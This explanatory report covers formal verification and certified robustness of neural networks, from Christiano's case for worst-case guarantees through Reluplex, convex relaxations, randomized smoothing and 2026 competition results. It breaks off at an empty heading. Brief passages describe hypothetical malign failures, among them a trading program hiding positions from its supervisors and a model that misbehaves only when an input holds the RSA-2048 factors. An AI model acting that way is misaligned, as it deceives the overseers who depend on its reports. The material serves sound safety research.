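# Formal verification and certified robustness of neural networks as routes to worst-case guarantees

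## What would verification have to deliver?

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system meets a precise description of how it should behave. Engineers have applied it to conventional software for decades, and in the late 2010s researchers began a sustained effort to apply it to neural networks, the programs behind most modern AI. A neural network turns one list of numbers into another. For example, it might take the brightness of each pixel in a photograph and produce a score for each possible label. It does this through layers of simple arithmetic with adjustable constants, called weights. A training procedure automatically adjusts the weights, often millions or billions of them, until the network does well on a large collection of examples. As a result, no designer can point to the line of code responsible for a given answer.

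A verifier tries to produce a certificate, a checkable argument that no input in a stated set makes the network violate a stated rule, called the specification. Most work so far concerns certified robustness, where the specification is that small changes to an input must not change the network's answer.

In February 2018, Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the attempt to make AI systems do what people want), named verification as one of three techniques that might stop a trained system from ever failing catastrophically. He wanted a worst-case guarantee, which is an assurance that a system behaves acceptably on every input in a stated set, not just on average.

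### Why a good test score is not enough

Developers usually judge a network by its average score on a test set, which is made up of examples held back from training. An average carries little information about rare events. Suppose a model passes n tests without a catastrophic failure, and that real use brings inputs of exactly the same kind, although it usually doesn't. If every failure rate from 0 to 1 seemed equally likely beforehand, the chance of at least one failure in the next m uses is m/(n + m + 1). After a million clean tests, the risk is about one half over the next million uses and 99.9% over the next billion. The starting assumption is pessimistic, but the scale is right, since a clean record justifies confidence only for about as many uses as there were tests.

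Some failures that random testing would almost never find are easy to find by deliberate search. *Identifying and eliminating bugs in learned predictive models* (Kohli, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2019) describes a photograph that a network classifies as a three-toed sloth with more than 99% confidence. After a particular change of at most 0.0078 to each pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, the same network classifies it as a race car, again with more than 99% confidence. The two pictures look alike to a person. The altered picture is an adversarial example, an input changed slightly so that the network gets it wrong.

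*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) shows why ordinary noise does not expose the problem. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of 10,000 inputs, each with a weight of 0.01 or −0.01, and every input shifts by 0.01. If the shifts are in random directions, their effects mostly cancel and the score moves by about 0.01. If each shift is in the direction that raises the score, the effects add up and the score moves by 1, a hundred times as much. This ratio grows with the number of inputs, and photographs have many pixels.

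Such failures can occur without an attacker or doctored pictures. Kohli and colleagues also describe agents that navigated mazes as well as people on average but failed completely on some surprisingly simple ones. Random sampling almost never found these mazes, but a deliberate search did. Greater skill alone has not removed the problem either. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research organisation FAR.AI, cites superhuman game-playing systems in the style of AlphaZero that remained highly vulnerable to attack, and raises the possibility that worst-case robustness will keep lagging behind average ability.

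### Which failures matter

Christiano had in mind systems powerful enough that a single failure could do quick and irreversible damage. He thought the difficulty of controlling their worst-case behaviour was one of the most likely reasons that AI built by roughly today's methods might be impossible to align.

Christiano's optimism depends on the narrow aim of excluding malign failures. He thought it neither necessary nor possible to exclude benign failures in the worst case. In a benign failure, as he used the term, the system meets a situation it cannot handle and performs poorly. For example, a delivery drone might fly in circles after a sensor freezes. Benign failures can kill people where the stakes are high, and attackers can exploit them as they exploit security holes, but they do not push events in any consistent direction. In a malign failure, the system remains competent but pursues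 a goal that nobody intended. An example would be a trading program that started to hide its positions from its supervisors under some rare market condition.

Christiano conceded that the distinction between an innocent mistake and a system working against people can be unclear. For example, a system might predict what a person wants and then search all available strategies for the one that best fits the prediction. A small error in the prediction is an innocent mistake, but the search will favour strategies that exploit it, and the person ends up with a capable system working against them. Christiano hoped that aiming for corrigible behaviour, in which the system leaves people able to correct it, would make the distinction clearer, but he called that hope highly speculative.

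Someone must also decide which outputs count as malign. Christiano gave this task to an overseer, a person or trusted system that examines an input together with the model's output. This makes the goal specific enough to work on, since the model must never, on any input, produce an output that the overseer would consider catastrophic. The approach depends heavily on the overseer being significantly smarter than the model. Christiano hoped to achieve this through amplification, in which a person answers questions with the help of many copies of an AI assistant. He suspected that earlier safety researchers were so pessimistic about reliability partly because they pictured models much smarter than their overseers.

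The goal is modest in one respect, since a model that refuses every request would meet it. Christiano's later version of the argument makes this explicit with a standard he called acceptability, which has to satisfy two conditions. First, people could be happy with a model that always behaves acceptably and earns a high reward on average. Second, requiring acceptable behaviour everywhere should not make a hard task much harder. Ordinary training can then handle average performance, and the worst-case guarantee only has to rule out catastrophes. His essay on *low stakes alignment* divides the alignment problem in roughly the same way, separating settings where a few mistakes are tolerable and further training can correct them from the handling of catastrophes.

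The other two entries on Christiano's list were adversarial training and transparency. Adversarial training uses a second system to search for inputs that cause a catastrophe, then trains the model on them. Transparency means looking inside the model to understand how it reaches its outputs, in order to predict when it would fail malignly. Christiano didn't work in any of these fields and presented his account as an outsider's view. For verification, he cited Reluplex, a solver that gives exact answers to questions about small networks, and *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples* (Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018), which describes how to train a network and its certificate together.

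### What a proof has to establish

Write f for the network, X for a set of inputs and S for the specification. Verification has to establish one statement:

for every x in X, the output f(x) satisfies S.

A very small network is enough to show what this involves. Its only unusual ingredient is the ReLU, the operation max(0, z), which passes positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero: ReLU(3) is 3 and ReLU(−3) is 0. Most of the networks in the verification literature consist of weighted sums with ReLUs between them. Let the network take two numbers and compute

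f(x₁, x₂) = 1 − ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − ReLU(x₂ − x₁).

The specification S requires the output to be nonnegative. One of the two ReLU terms is always zero and the other equals the absolute difference between the inputs, so the network violates S exactly when its inputs differ by more than 1.

For X, researchers most often choose a norm ball, meaning all inputs within a set distance of a given input. An L-infinity ball limits the change to each coordinate, while an L2 ball limits the straight-line distance. Around the point (0.5, 0.5), the L-infinity ball of radius 0.4 is a square that includes its corner (0.9, 0.9). The L2 ball of the same radius is a disc that excludes that corner. For an image classifier, the property to verify is usually that every picture in the ball around a test picture gets the test picture's correct label. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs for which a verifier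 proves this property. If a network labels 90 of 100 test pictures correctly and a verifier certifies 60 of those 90, its certified accuracy is 60%.

The statement is false for the L-infinity ball of radius 0.51 around (0.5, 0.5), since the output at (1.01, −0.01) is −0.02. But the inputs that violate it lie in two corners of the square that together make up one part in 2,601 of its area. A test of 1,000 random inputs would have a 68% chance of missing them all.

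A cleverer search would find those corners at once, but the field's experience suggests that even a clever search is no substitute for a proof. The standard attack on image classifiers, projected gradient descent, repeatedly nudges the input in whatever direction makes the answer worse. *Scalable Verified Training for Provably Robust Image Classification* (Gowal, 2019) shows a case in which this attack misses the worst input, and a network that withstands it may still fail against another attack. Kohli and colleagues report that many models that looked robust against weak attacks had essentially 0% accuracy against stronger ones. Testing every possible input is also infeasible. A grey image of 28 by 28 pixels has about 10⁵⁴⁸ variants if each pixel may move by up to two of its 255 steps in either direction.

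Christiano illustrated the general difficulty by supposing that it takes 2ᴺ seconds to find the Nth failure. A thousandfold increase in computing time then yields only about ten more failures, and others will appear outside training because the world is many times more complex than any training procedure. He later gave the example of a model that behaves well unless its input contains the prime factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number whose factors nobody had published. Even an adversary who understood this model perfectly could not produce an input that makes it behave badly. Years later, somebody might publish the factors, and the model would behave badly when it encountered them in its input.

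A search that finds nothing therefore cannot distinguish a safe model from the RSA-2048 model. A proof of safety rules out such a model, provided the verifier is sound, meaning that it never declares a false property proved. No sound verifier could certify the RSA-2048 model over all inputs, even if nobody ever finds the factors, because the property is false for that model.

The small network also shows that a sound verifier can fail to prove a true property. Suppose a crude verifier computes the largest value each ReLU term could take and subtracts both from 1. In the ball of radius 0.2, the inputs lie between 0.3 and 0.7, so neither term can exceed 0.4 and the output is at least 0.2. This bound is a valid certificate, although the true minimum is 0.6. At radius 0.4, each term could reach 0.8, and the crude bound falls to −0.6. The property still holds, with a true minimum of 0.2, but the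 verifier cannot prove it because it does not account for the fact that the two terms are never both positive. Such a verifier is sound but not complete. A complete verifier, given enough time, can determine whether any given property holds. Here it could treat inputs with x₁ ≥ x₂ and inputs with x₂ ≥ x₁ as separate cases, which makes the bound exact because one term is zero in each case.

Christiano's later version brings the adversary's search closer to this kind of reasoning by letting the adversary describe an input instead of producing one. The overseer then judges whether the model would behave unacceptably in the situation described. Christiano called such a description a pseudo-input, and one example is "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048". He had already observed in 2018 that a proof system in effect widens the set of attacks an adversary may use, which makes the search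 easier and the certificate shorter. Pseudo-inputs extend that idea to cases where no formal proof system is available. Christiano set two requirements for the descriptions allowed. A good model must still be able to pass, which rules out descriptions like "inputs that would make the model want to kill everyone", and any real misbehaviour must correspond to some description that the adversary can find. Meeting both requirements at once is an unsolved research problem.

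The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano later founded, has pursued a weaker target. *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* addresses the same difficulty, that catastrophic inputs may be too rare for a red team (a group that hunts for failures) to find even one, and proposes estimating how often they occur. *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* estimates the probability that C(M(x)) = 1, where M is the model, C is a test that returns 1 for a catastrophic output, and x is drawn from a chosen distribution of inputs. ARC plans to train a model until a robust estimate of this kind is acceptably small. This target no longer covers every x, so meeting it gives no assurance about inputs that are improbable under the chosen distribution.

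### Complexity and specification

Christiano saw at least two obstacles to verification. The first is complexity, because it is very hard to prove anything about a network large enough to be interesting. The small network above needed two cases because it had one pair of ReLUs that mattered. Each additional ReLU can double the number of cases, and a practical network has many thousands of ReLUs.

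He did not think this was clearly hopeless, for two reasons. One is that developers can train the model to be easy to verify. Raghunathan and colleagues had just done so for networks with one hidden layer, meaning one layer of ReLUs or similar units between input and output. Their certificate is a formula that the training procedure can improve along with the weights. Later work supports him, but also shows how much verification can depend on such training. In *Enabling certification of verification-agnostic networks via memory-efficient semidefinite programming* (2020), Dathathri, Dvijotham and colleagues observe that the widely used linear-programming methods work well only on networks trained to make verification easier. A developer who trains for performance alone will find it much harder to get a certificate afterwards.

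Christiano's other reason was that the property might be "easy", meaning that the model satisfies it with slack. The crude verifier above succeeded at radius 0.2 because the true minimum, 0.6, left room for a loose bound, and it failed at radius 0.4 because there was too little room. If a model stays far away from catastrophe, a rough argument that takes little compute may be enough to prove it. In a later exchange, he explained that a property is easy if, for instance, it holds for a model with random weights, or for some model close to any given one. If the task takes up nearly all of the model's capacity and the property takes up hardly any, verification need not add much to the compute used for training. Avoiding malign failure is plausibly easy in this sense, since a random network is not competent enough to pursue any goal, but nobody has shown that it stays easy for a network that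 is competent enough.

The second obstacle, specification, at first looked to Christiano more like a deal-breaker. A computer can check that a label stays the same throughout a norm ball, but no one knows how to write an overseer's judgment that an output is not catastrophic as a formula over the network's outputs. Kohli and colleagues, who worked on verification themselves, also said that specifications of correct behaviour are often difficult to state precisely. Christiano suggested some ways around the problem, such as using a slow but trusted model of the overseer as the specification, but thought none of them satisfactory on its own. In *low stakes alignment* he said that finding a good objective to train a model on is probably much like finding a good specification to verify it against.

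## How can a property be proved for every input?

A verifier cannot check every input in a norm ball separately, so it analyzes the network's arithmetic instead. An exact solver works through the cases in which each ReLU passes its input on or outputs zero. A convex relaxation replaces each ReLU with simpler constraints, which is faster but gives looser bounds.

### Reluplex

Both approaches use linear programming, a standard technique for problems in which every constraint only adds variables or multiplies them by constants. The weighted sums in a network and the limits of an L-infinity ball both have this form. An algorithm called simplex either finds values that satisfy all the constraints or shows that no such values exist. To verify a property, the user uses the solver to search for an input in X that violates the specification S. The property holds if no such input exists; otherwise,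 the solver returns one as a counterexample.

The ReLUs are the only part of the problem that simplex cannot handle directly, because each has two linear cases, active (input at least 0) and inactive (input at most 0). A naive solver could run simplex once for every combination of cases, but n ReLUs have 2ⁿ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 ReLUs.

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) avoids most of these cases by extending simplex. Simplex starts with values that satisfy the equations but may lie outside their permitted bounds, then corrects them one after another. Reluplex represents each ReLU by a pair of variables, one for its input and one for its output, and temporarily allows the output variable to differ from the ReLU of the input variable. It then corrects mismatched pairs much as simplex corrects out-of-bounds values.

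One example is a network that computes y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), which is the absolute value of x. The query is whether any x between 0 and 1 gives a y between 0.5 and 1. All variables start at 0.

1. The output y is too small, so the solver raises it to 0.5. To keep the sum correct, it also raises the output of the first ReLU to 0.5.
2. The first ReLU now has an input of 0 and an output of 0.5, so the solver raises its input to 0.5.
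3. That input equals x, so x becomes 0.5. The input of the second ReLU becomes −0.5, which agrees with its output of 0.

Every constraint now holds, and the solver has found x = 0.5 without splitting the problem into cases. On harder queries, repairing one pair can keep breaking another. Once Reluplex has repaired the same pair five times, it splits the problem into two cases, one where the ReLU is active and one where it is inactive. It also tightens the bounds on each variable as it runs. If the bounds show that a ReLU's input is always positive, that ReLU needs no split. Katz and colleagues found that splitting on about 10% of the ReLUs often settled all the others.

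### Why the worst case is hard

Refinements of this kind are unlikely to remove the exponential worst case. Katz and colleagues argued that deciding whether a ReLU network has an input that violates a given property is NP-complete. Checking a proposed violation is quick, but an algorithm that quickly found one whenever it existed would also give a fast way to solve a large family of problems for which nobody knows a fast method.

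The argument turns a logic puzzle called 3-SAT into a network. The puzzle has variables that are true (1) or false (0) and a list of clauses, each of which requires at least one of three conditions to hold. If the conditions have values q₁, q₂ and q₃, the network computes

1 − ReLU(1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃),

which is 0 if all three are false and 1 otherwise. With k clauses, the sum of these terms reaches k only if every clause holds, so a solver that can tell whether the output ever reaches k can solve the puzzle. The inputs also have to be exactly 0 or 1. The lecture notes by Bollig (2026), *Verification of Neural Networks*, enforce this by requiring ReLU(q − 0.5) + ReLU(0.5 − q) − 0.5 to equal zero, which happens only at those two values.

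Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, repaired gaps in the original proof and showed that the problem stays NP-hard even for networks with one hidden layer and one output. But if the number of ReLUs stays below a fixed cap, the time needed grows only polynomially with the size of the rest of the problem.

Bollig notes that proving that no violation exists is coNP-complete. So unless NP equals coNP, which most complexity theorists doubt, no proof system can provide short, quickly checkable certificates for every true property of every network. This does not rule out what Christiano hoped for, because he needed short certificates only for easy properties of networks that developers had trained to be verifiable.

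### Collision avoidance for drones

Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its developers had replaced a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, whose size was a concern for certified aircraft hardware, with 45 networks that together took up less than 3 megabytes. Each network has 300 ReLUs in six hidden layers. It takes five numbers describing the distance, angles and speeds of two aircraft and scores five possible instructions: "clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The system chooses the instruction with the lowest score. Earlier certification work had relied on 1.5 million simulated encounters, which cannot exclude a fault between the tested points.

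The first experiment compared solvers on eight simple queries, with a four-hour limit per query. Reluplex solved all eight, the slowest in 93 seconds. Gurobi, a commercial optimiser, solved three in about a second each and ran out of time whenever it had to split cases. Z3, a widely used general-purpose logic solver, solved none. However, each query was a search for an input that pushes an output above some value, and such an input always existed. The comparison therefore measures how fast the solvers find examples, not how fast they prove that none exist. Z3 was also slowed by its exact arithmetic, which takes much longer than the rounded arithmetic in Reluplex.

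Proofs took far longer. The first property requires the score for "clear of conflict" to stay at or below 1,500 when an intruder is at least 55,948 feet (about 17 kilometres) away and much slower than the drone. Reluplex proved this for 41 of the 45 networks, taking about 2.7 hours per network (394,517 seconds in total), and timed out on the other four. It needed about 37,000 splits per network, a tiny fraction of 2³⁰⁰ cases.

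The difficulty of a proof depends heavily on the question. Reluplex proved that 42 networks never report "clear of conflict" when an intruder is directly ahead and moving away more slowly than the drone, taking about five minutes per network. It timed out on a property covering almost the whole input range of a single network. For another property, it found a counterexample that confirmed a fault already seen in simulation. Katz and colleagues also checked robustness around individual inputs. At one input, the proof took 6 seconds for an L-infinity radius of 0.01 and about four hours for a radius of 0.1.

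In exact arithmetic, Reluplex is sound and complete. The version that produced these results rounded its numbers, because exact fractions would have made it at least ten times slower. It checked the accumulated rounding error every 5,000 steps and corrected it when it grew too large. Katz and colleagues acknowledged that this does not guarantee soundness, so the results are slightly weaker than mathematical proofs.

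### Convex relaxation

Many properties have enough slack that a verifier can prove them without knowing exactly what each ReLU does. Suppose a ReLU has input z and output h, and the verifier knows that z lies between l and u. If l and u are both positive or both negative, the ReLU has only one case and needs no approximation. If l is negative and u is positive, a convex relaxation replaces h = ReLU(z) with three inequalities:

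- h ≥ 0
- h ≥ z
- h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

On a graph of h against z, these inequalities enclose a triangle. Its lower two sides are the ReLU, and its upper side is the straight line joining the ReLU's two endpoints. Every true pair (z, h) lies in the triangle, so the method is sound, meaning that a property that holds throughout the relaxed network also holds for the real one. The method is fast because a single linear program covers all the cases, but it is not complete because the triangle also contains pairs that no input can produce.

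Suppose h₁ = ReLU(x) and h₂ = ReLU(−x), with x between −1 and 1. Interval bounds, which track only the lowest and highest value of each quantity, allow h₁ and h₂ to both reach 1, so they give only h₁ + h₂ ≤ 2. The linear relaxation gives h₁ ≤ (x + 1)/2 and h₂ ≤ (1 − x)/2. Adding these cancels x and gives h₁ + h₂ ≤ 1, which is the true maximum. This bound is tighter because the relaxation tracks how both outputs depend on the same x.

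The relaxation is less successful with h₁ − h₂ − x, which is 0 for every x. It permits x = 0, h₁ = 0.5 and h₂ = 0, so its best upper bound is 0.5. This proves that the expression never exceeds 0.6, but not that it never exceeds 0.1. Splitting the input range at x = 0 removes the error. For x ≥ 0, h₁ = x and h₂ = 0, and for x ≤ 0, h₁ = 0 and h₂ = −x. The bound is exactly 0 in both cases.

Branch and bound turns this remedy into a general method. The verifier bounds the whole problem with a relaxation, and if the bound is too loose, it splits the problem and bounds each part again. It discards every part that it has proved safe and stops if it finds a real violation. If it splits on every uncertain ReLU, only exact linear problems remain, so the method is complete. It may still have to check 2ⁿ parts, but a good relaxation can let it discard most of them early. Today's leading verifiers work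 this way.

### Training a network with its certificate

A verifier can certify an image by minimising the correct label's score minus a wrong label's score over the relaxed network. If the minimum is positive for every wrong label, no perturbation within the norm ball can change the predicted label. But this requires solving one linear program per wrong label for every image, which is too slow to repeat throughout training.

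Wong and Kolter (2018), in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, used duality to avoid solving these programs. Every linear minimisation problem has a dual, which is a maximisation problem. Any permitted solution to the dual, even a poor one, gives a lower bound on the true minimum. The proof above that h₁ + h₂ ≤ 1 used the same principle, establishing the bound by adding two known inequalities, without any search.

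Wong and Kolter showed that the dual has the form of a network running backwards, almost identical to backpropagation, the calculation that ordinary training uses to find how each weight affects the error. Signals pass unchanged through ReLUs that are always active and stop at those that are always inactive. At an uncertain ReLU, the method multiplies the signal by u/(u − l), which is one half when z ranges from −1 to 1. This fixed choice always gives a valid bound, though perhaps not the best one. The same calculation, applied layer by layer, gives l and u.

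Training reduces a measure of error called the loss, and one backward pass gives an upper limit on its worst-case value. This limit changes smoothly enough with the weights that ordinary training methods can reduce it directly. The network learns to classify its training images correctly and in a way that makes a proof possible.

Early results came from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with changes of up to 0.1 to each pixel on a scale from 0 to 1. Wong and Kolter's network misclassified 1.80% of unaltered test images, and they proved that no attack of this size could raise the error above 5.82%. An ordinary network of the same design had an error of 1.07%, but an attack using projected gradient descent raised it to 81.68%. The loss of accuracy was larger on Fashion-MNIST, a harder set of clothing pictures, where the error on unaltered images rose from 9.36% to 21.73% and the proven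 limit was 34.53%. Training the MNIST network took about five hours on one graphics processor and between 100 and 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary training.

Raghunathan and colleagues had taken a different approach for networks with one hidden layer. They used the fact that a score margin can change by at most the size of the pixel change times the network's greatest total sensitivity to its pixels anywhere in the ball. In a one-layer network, this sensitivity depends on the image only through which hidden units are active, so their method drops the image and lets each unit be anywhere between off and on. The resulting problem closely resembles MAXCUT, the NP-hard problem of dividing a graph into two groups with as many connections as possible between them.

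A well-known approximation to MAXCUT uses semidefinite programming, which optimises over matrices instead of separate numbers. It replaces each product of two unknowns with one entry of a matrix and requires the matrix to be positive semidefinite, a condition that every matrix of real products satisfies. The resulting upper limit on the sensitivity depends only on the weights, so one calculation for each pair of labels covers every image. Raghunathan and colleagues trained the variables of this problem's dual together with the network's weights. For MNIST with the same pixel limit of 0.1, they proved that no attack could raise the error above 35%, while the error on unaltered images was 4.2%.

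Much of the gap between 35% and 5.82% comes from the networks, because Wong and Kolter's method also works on deeper ones with convolutional layers, which suit images. For a fairer comparison, Wong and Kolter trained a network of the same small design, and Raghunathan and colleagues applied both certificates to both networks:

| Certificate used in training | Error under attack | Semidefinite limit | Linear limit |
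|---|---|---|---|
| Semidefinite | 15% | 35% | 99% |
| Linear | 22% | 93% | 26% |

Each certificate is informative only for the network trained with it. It guarantees almost nothing about the other network, even though the attack results suggest that both are fairly robust. Developers who follow Christiano's suggestion and train for verifiability may therefore have to choose the verifier before training.

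Later semidefinite methods relaxed this requirement somewhat. *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples* (Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) extended the approach to ReLU networks of any depth and obtained meaningful guarantees for three networks trained without it. *On the Tightness of Semidefinite Relaxations for Certifying Robustness to Adversarial Examples* (Zhang, 2020) proved that the 2018 certificate is exact for one hidden layer under mild assumptions, and explained why it is usually too conservative for several hidden layers.

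### The convex relaxation barrier

By 2019, researchers had proposed many linear relaxations that treat each ReLU separately. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) showed in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* that none of these can give a better bound than the full triangle relaxation with the tightest values of l and u that the relaxation itself can provide. Working with the dual does not help, because the best dual bound is the same.

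They then measured this limit by solving the relaxed problems exactly, in experiments that used more than 22 years of processor time. On an adversarially trained MNIST network with two hidden layers of 100 ReLUs, projected gradient descent produced an error of 15.86% with pixel changes of up to 0.1. Wong and Kolter's fast method could prove only that the error was at most 71.34%, and the best possible relaxation lowered this bound to 61.59%. An exact solver with an hour per problem lowered it to 34.37%. So for at least 27% of the test images, the network's answer was provably stable, but no relaxation of this type could prove it.

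The barrier mattered much less for a network trained with Wong and Kolter's method. The best relaxation bounded the worst-case error at 17.24%, close to the true value of 14.45%. The fast method's bound was only slightly worse, at 18.32%. Salman and colleagues therefore concluded that the barrier does not necessarily prevent certified training.

The expression h₁ − h₂ − x shows why the relaxation is loose. The triangle is the smallest convex set that contains a single ReLU, but relaxing two ReLUs separately allows combinations of outputs that never occur. One remedy is to relax several neurons jointly. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) instead relaxes each ReLU together with the weighted sum that feeds it, which gives tighter bounds while still treating one neuron at a time.

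The precision of the bounds also depends on how the network represents the function. A network that always outputs 0 and has no ReLUs computes the same function as h₁ − h₂ − x, and even interval bounds are exact for it. *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (2023) proves more generally that every convex piecewise-linear function of one variable can be represented by some ReLU network that the triangle relaxation analyses exactly. Joint relaxations of several neurons extend this result to non-convex piecewise-linear functions of one variable.

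*Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (2024) proves that even relaxations covering many neurons at once are incomplete, meaning that they cannot analyse every network exactly, however much computation they use. They become complete only if the verifier also rewrites the network into an equivalent form or splits the problem into convex regions, as branch and bound does.

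## How large a network can be certified, and how strongly?

Exact solvers and convex relaxations analyze the arithmetic of every layer, so they slow down as networks grow. Randomized smoothing uses only the network's outputs from many runs, so it works for networks of any size and design.

### Certifying by majority vote

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter gave the method its standard form in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019). Take any classifier f and an input x. Add random, normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to every number in x, run f on the result, and repeat. The smoothed classifier g returns the label that f gives most often:

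g(x) = the label c with the highest P(f(x + η) = c), where η is the noise.

Suppose f returns c on at least a share p of the noisy copies, and p is more than one half. Then g returns c for every input within an L2 distance of

R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

from x. Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the value below which a share p of a standard normal distribution lies. For p = 0.99 it is about 2.33.

To see why this holds, picture the noisy copies as a cloud around x. If an attacker changes x by δ, the whole cloud shifts by δ. In the worst case, f returns c in a region that contains a share p of the old cloud and as little as possible of the new one. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a 1933 result about statistical tests, identifies that region as everything on one side of a flat boundary at right angles to the shift. Only noise along the direction of the shift then matters, and f returns c on a share

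Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ)

of the new cloud, where ‖δ‖ is the length of the shift. This share stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖ is less than R. Any other classifier with the same p does at least as well, so the guarantee requires no knowledge of f.

With σ = 0.5, on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, and p = 0.99, R is about 1.16. This covers changing one colour value from 0 to 1, but only much smaller changes when every pixel can change. A standard ImageNet photograph consists of 150,528 numbers, so an L2 distance of 1.16 spread evenly over them changes each by 1.16/√150,528, or about 0.003. The L-infinity guarantee is therefore only about 0.76/255, less than one step on the 0–255 brightness scale.

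In 2019, Cohen and colleagues' defence was the only certified one that worked on ImageNet. It reached a certified accuracy of 49% at an L2 radius of 0.5 and 37% at a radius of 1. *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) raised the figure at radius 0.5 to 71% by using a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to remove the noise before classifying.

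### What smoothing costs

Nobody can compute p exactly, so the user estimates a lower bound from a sample of runs. If 100,000 runs all return the same label, p is at least 0.99993 with 99.9% confidence, which gives a radius of 3.8σ. If only 10,000 runs are made and all agree, the radius is 3.2σ, so ten times as many runs increase the radius by about a fifth. In *LipNeXt* (2026), Hu, Hu and Fredrikson say that certifying an image usually takes thousands to tens of thousands of runs, and that most researchers have therefore certified at most 1,000 test images.

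Sampling also leaves a small chance of a false certificate, usually below 0.1% per image. Hu and colleagues consider this too high for security-critical uses. A rate of one in a thousand matters when an attacker can try many images. The guarantee also covers only g. The original network f may still change its answer after a tiny change to the input, so the user has to deploy the slow, voting version.

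Three papers from 2020 prove that a better choice of noise will not make randomized smoothing work for L-infinity changes to large images. One, *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (Kumar, Levine et al.), shows that if the noise is independent and identically distributed across d inputs, the largest L-infinity radius that can be certified shrinks in proportion to 1/√d. Another, *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* (Blum, Dick et al.), allows any noise distribution and shows that the noise on nearly every pixel must grow with √d to keep the radius fixed. By the formula above, certifying a radius of 8/255 on an ImageNet photograph with p = 0.99 would take σ = 5.2. That is more than five times the range from black to white, too much noise for any classifier to recognise the image.

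*Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (Yang, Duan and colleagues, 2020) traces the limit to the information that smoothing uses. A method that uses only how often each label occurs under noise cannot certify an L-infinity radius much beyond order 1/√d. A stronger guarantee requires further information about the network.

### Exact verification in 2026

The best evidence on verifiers that do analyse the network comes from an annual competition, VNN-COMP, which runs every tool on hardware of equal cost. Each problem, called an instance, consists of a network, a property and a time limit. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), reports results for 13 tools, up from the seven ranked in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues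 (2025).

The winner, as in every year since 2021, was α,β-CROWN. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 instances in the regular track, proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to 1,182. It uses branch and bound with two refinements that suit graphics processors:

- Below an uncertain ReLU, any straight line through the origin with a slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid lower bound. Wong and Kolter's method fixed this slope in advance. α,β-CROWN treats it as an adjustable number, α, and tunes it separately for each ReLU to tighten the final bound.
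- When the verifier splits a ReLU into its two cases, a second set of numbers, β, builds the extra constraint into the bound calculation. The verifier no longer has to solve a linear program for each case, and can bound thousands of cases at once.

Almost a third of the instances behind the 94% success rate come from a sentence-classification benchmark whose networks have about 4,000 parameters (adjustable constants). The winner settled all of these and 91% of the rest. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry that searches for a counterexample and then tries two relaxations without splitting, settled 46% of the track's instances. However, the designers of several benchmarks had removed the easiest instances beforehand.

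Vibecheck came second, settling 3,108 instances. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University created it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. It combines mostly known techniques but beat several tools that research groups had developed over many years. Implementing these techniques well is evidently no longer much of an obstacle.

Progress since Reluplex is clearest on ACAS Xu, the collision-avoidance networks. Reluplex needed hours for some proofs and ran out of time on others. Three tools have since settled all 186 queries within the competition's limit of 116 seconds each, and α,β-CROWN finished many of the proofs in about two seconds. Faster hardware explains part of the speedup, but the networks are the same size as in 2017.

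### Why parameter counts mislead

The largest network in the competition was VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. The verifier α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties tested on that network, but it settled only 123 of 200 instances on two vision transformers with about 70,000 parameters each.

The time limit averaged 20 minutes per instance for VGG-16 but was 100 seconds for the transformers. The properties also differed. Some VGG-16 instances let only one pixel change, while others let all 150,528 input values change. When few inputs can change, or when they can change only slightly, most ReLUs stay either active or inactive, however many weights feed into them. Five tools settled every instance of another benchmark, which includes networks with up to 67 million parameters but only two inputs.

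The kind of arithmetic a network uses also matters. Transformers, the design behind today's language models, use attention, which multiplies quantities that both depend on the input and then applies exponentials and division. If x lies between −1 and 1, the true range of x times x is 0 to 1, but a verifier that treats the two factors as unrelated gets −1 to 1. Splitting every ReLU would remove the error in a pure ReLU network, but a transformer is still nonlinear after those splits. The verifier also has to split the ranges of other quantities, and no fixed number of cases makes the problem exact.

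The competition's transformers are also very simplified. They have two or three layers and classify small photographs with about 60% accuracy, and their designers replaced layer normalisation, a standard component, with something easier to verify. Each pixel could change by only 1/255. The result of 123 out of 200 is for hard cases, because the designers removed images that a simple relaxation could certify.

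One tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer instances, but this result is doubtful because ACT gave ten wrong answers on other benchmarks. The transformer benchmark's designers also warn that it may fail to expose a faulty verifier, because they removed most images for which an attack succeeded.

Two networks can compute the same function, yet one can be harder to verify than the other. The competition's ReluSplitter benchmark rewrites networks to make more of their ReLUs uncertain without changing any output. The top two tools settled all of these instances, but SuperSimple settled only 43%.

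### How much accuracy can be certified

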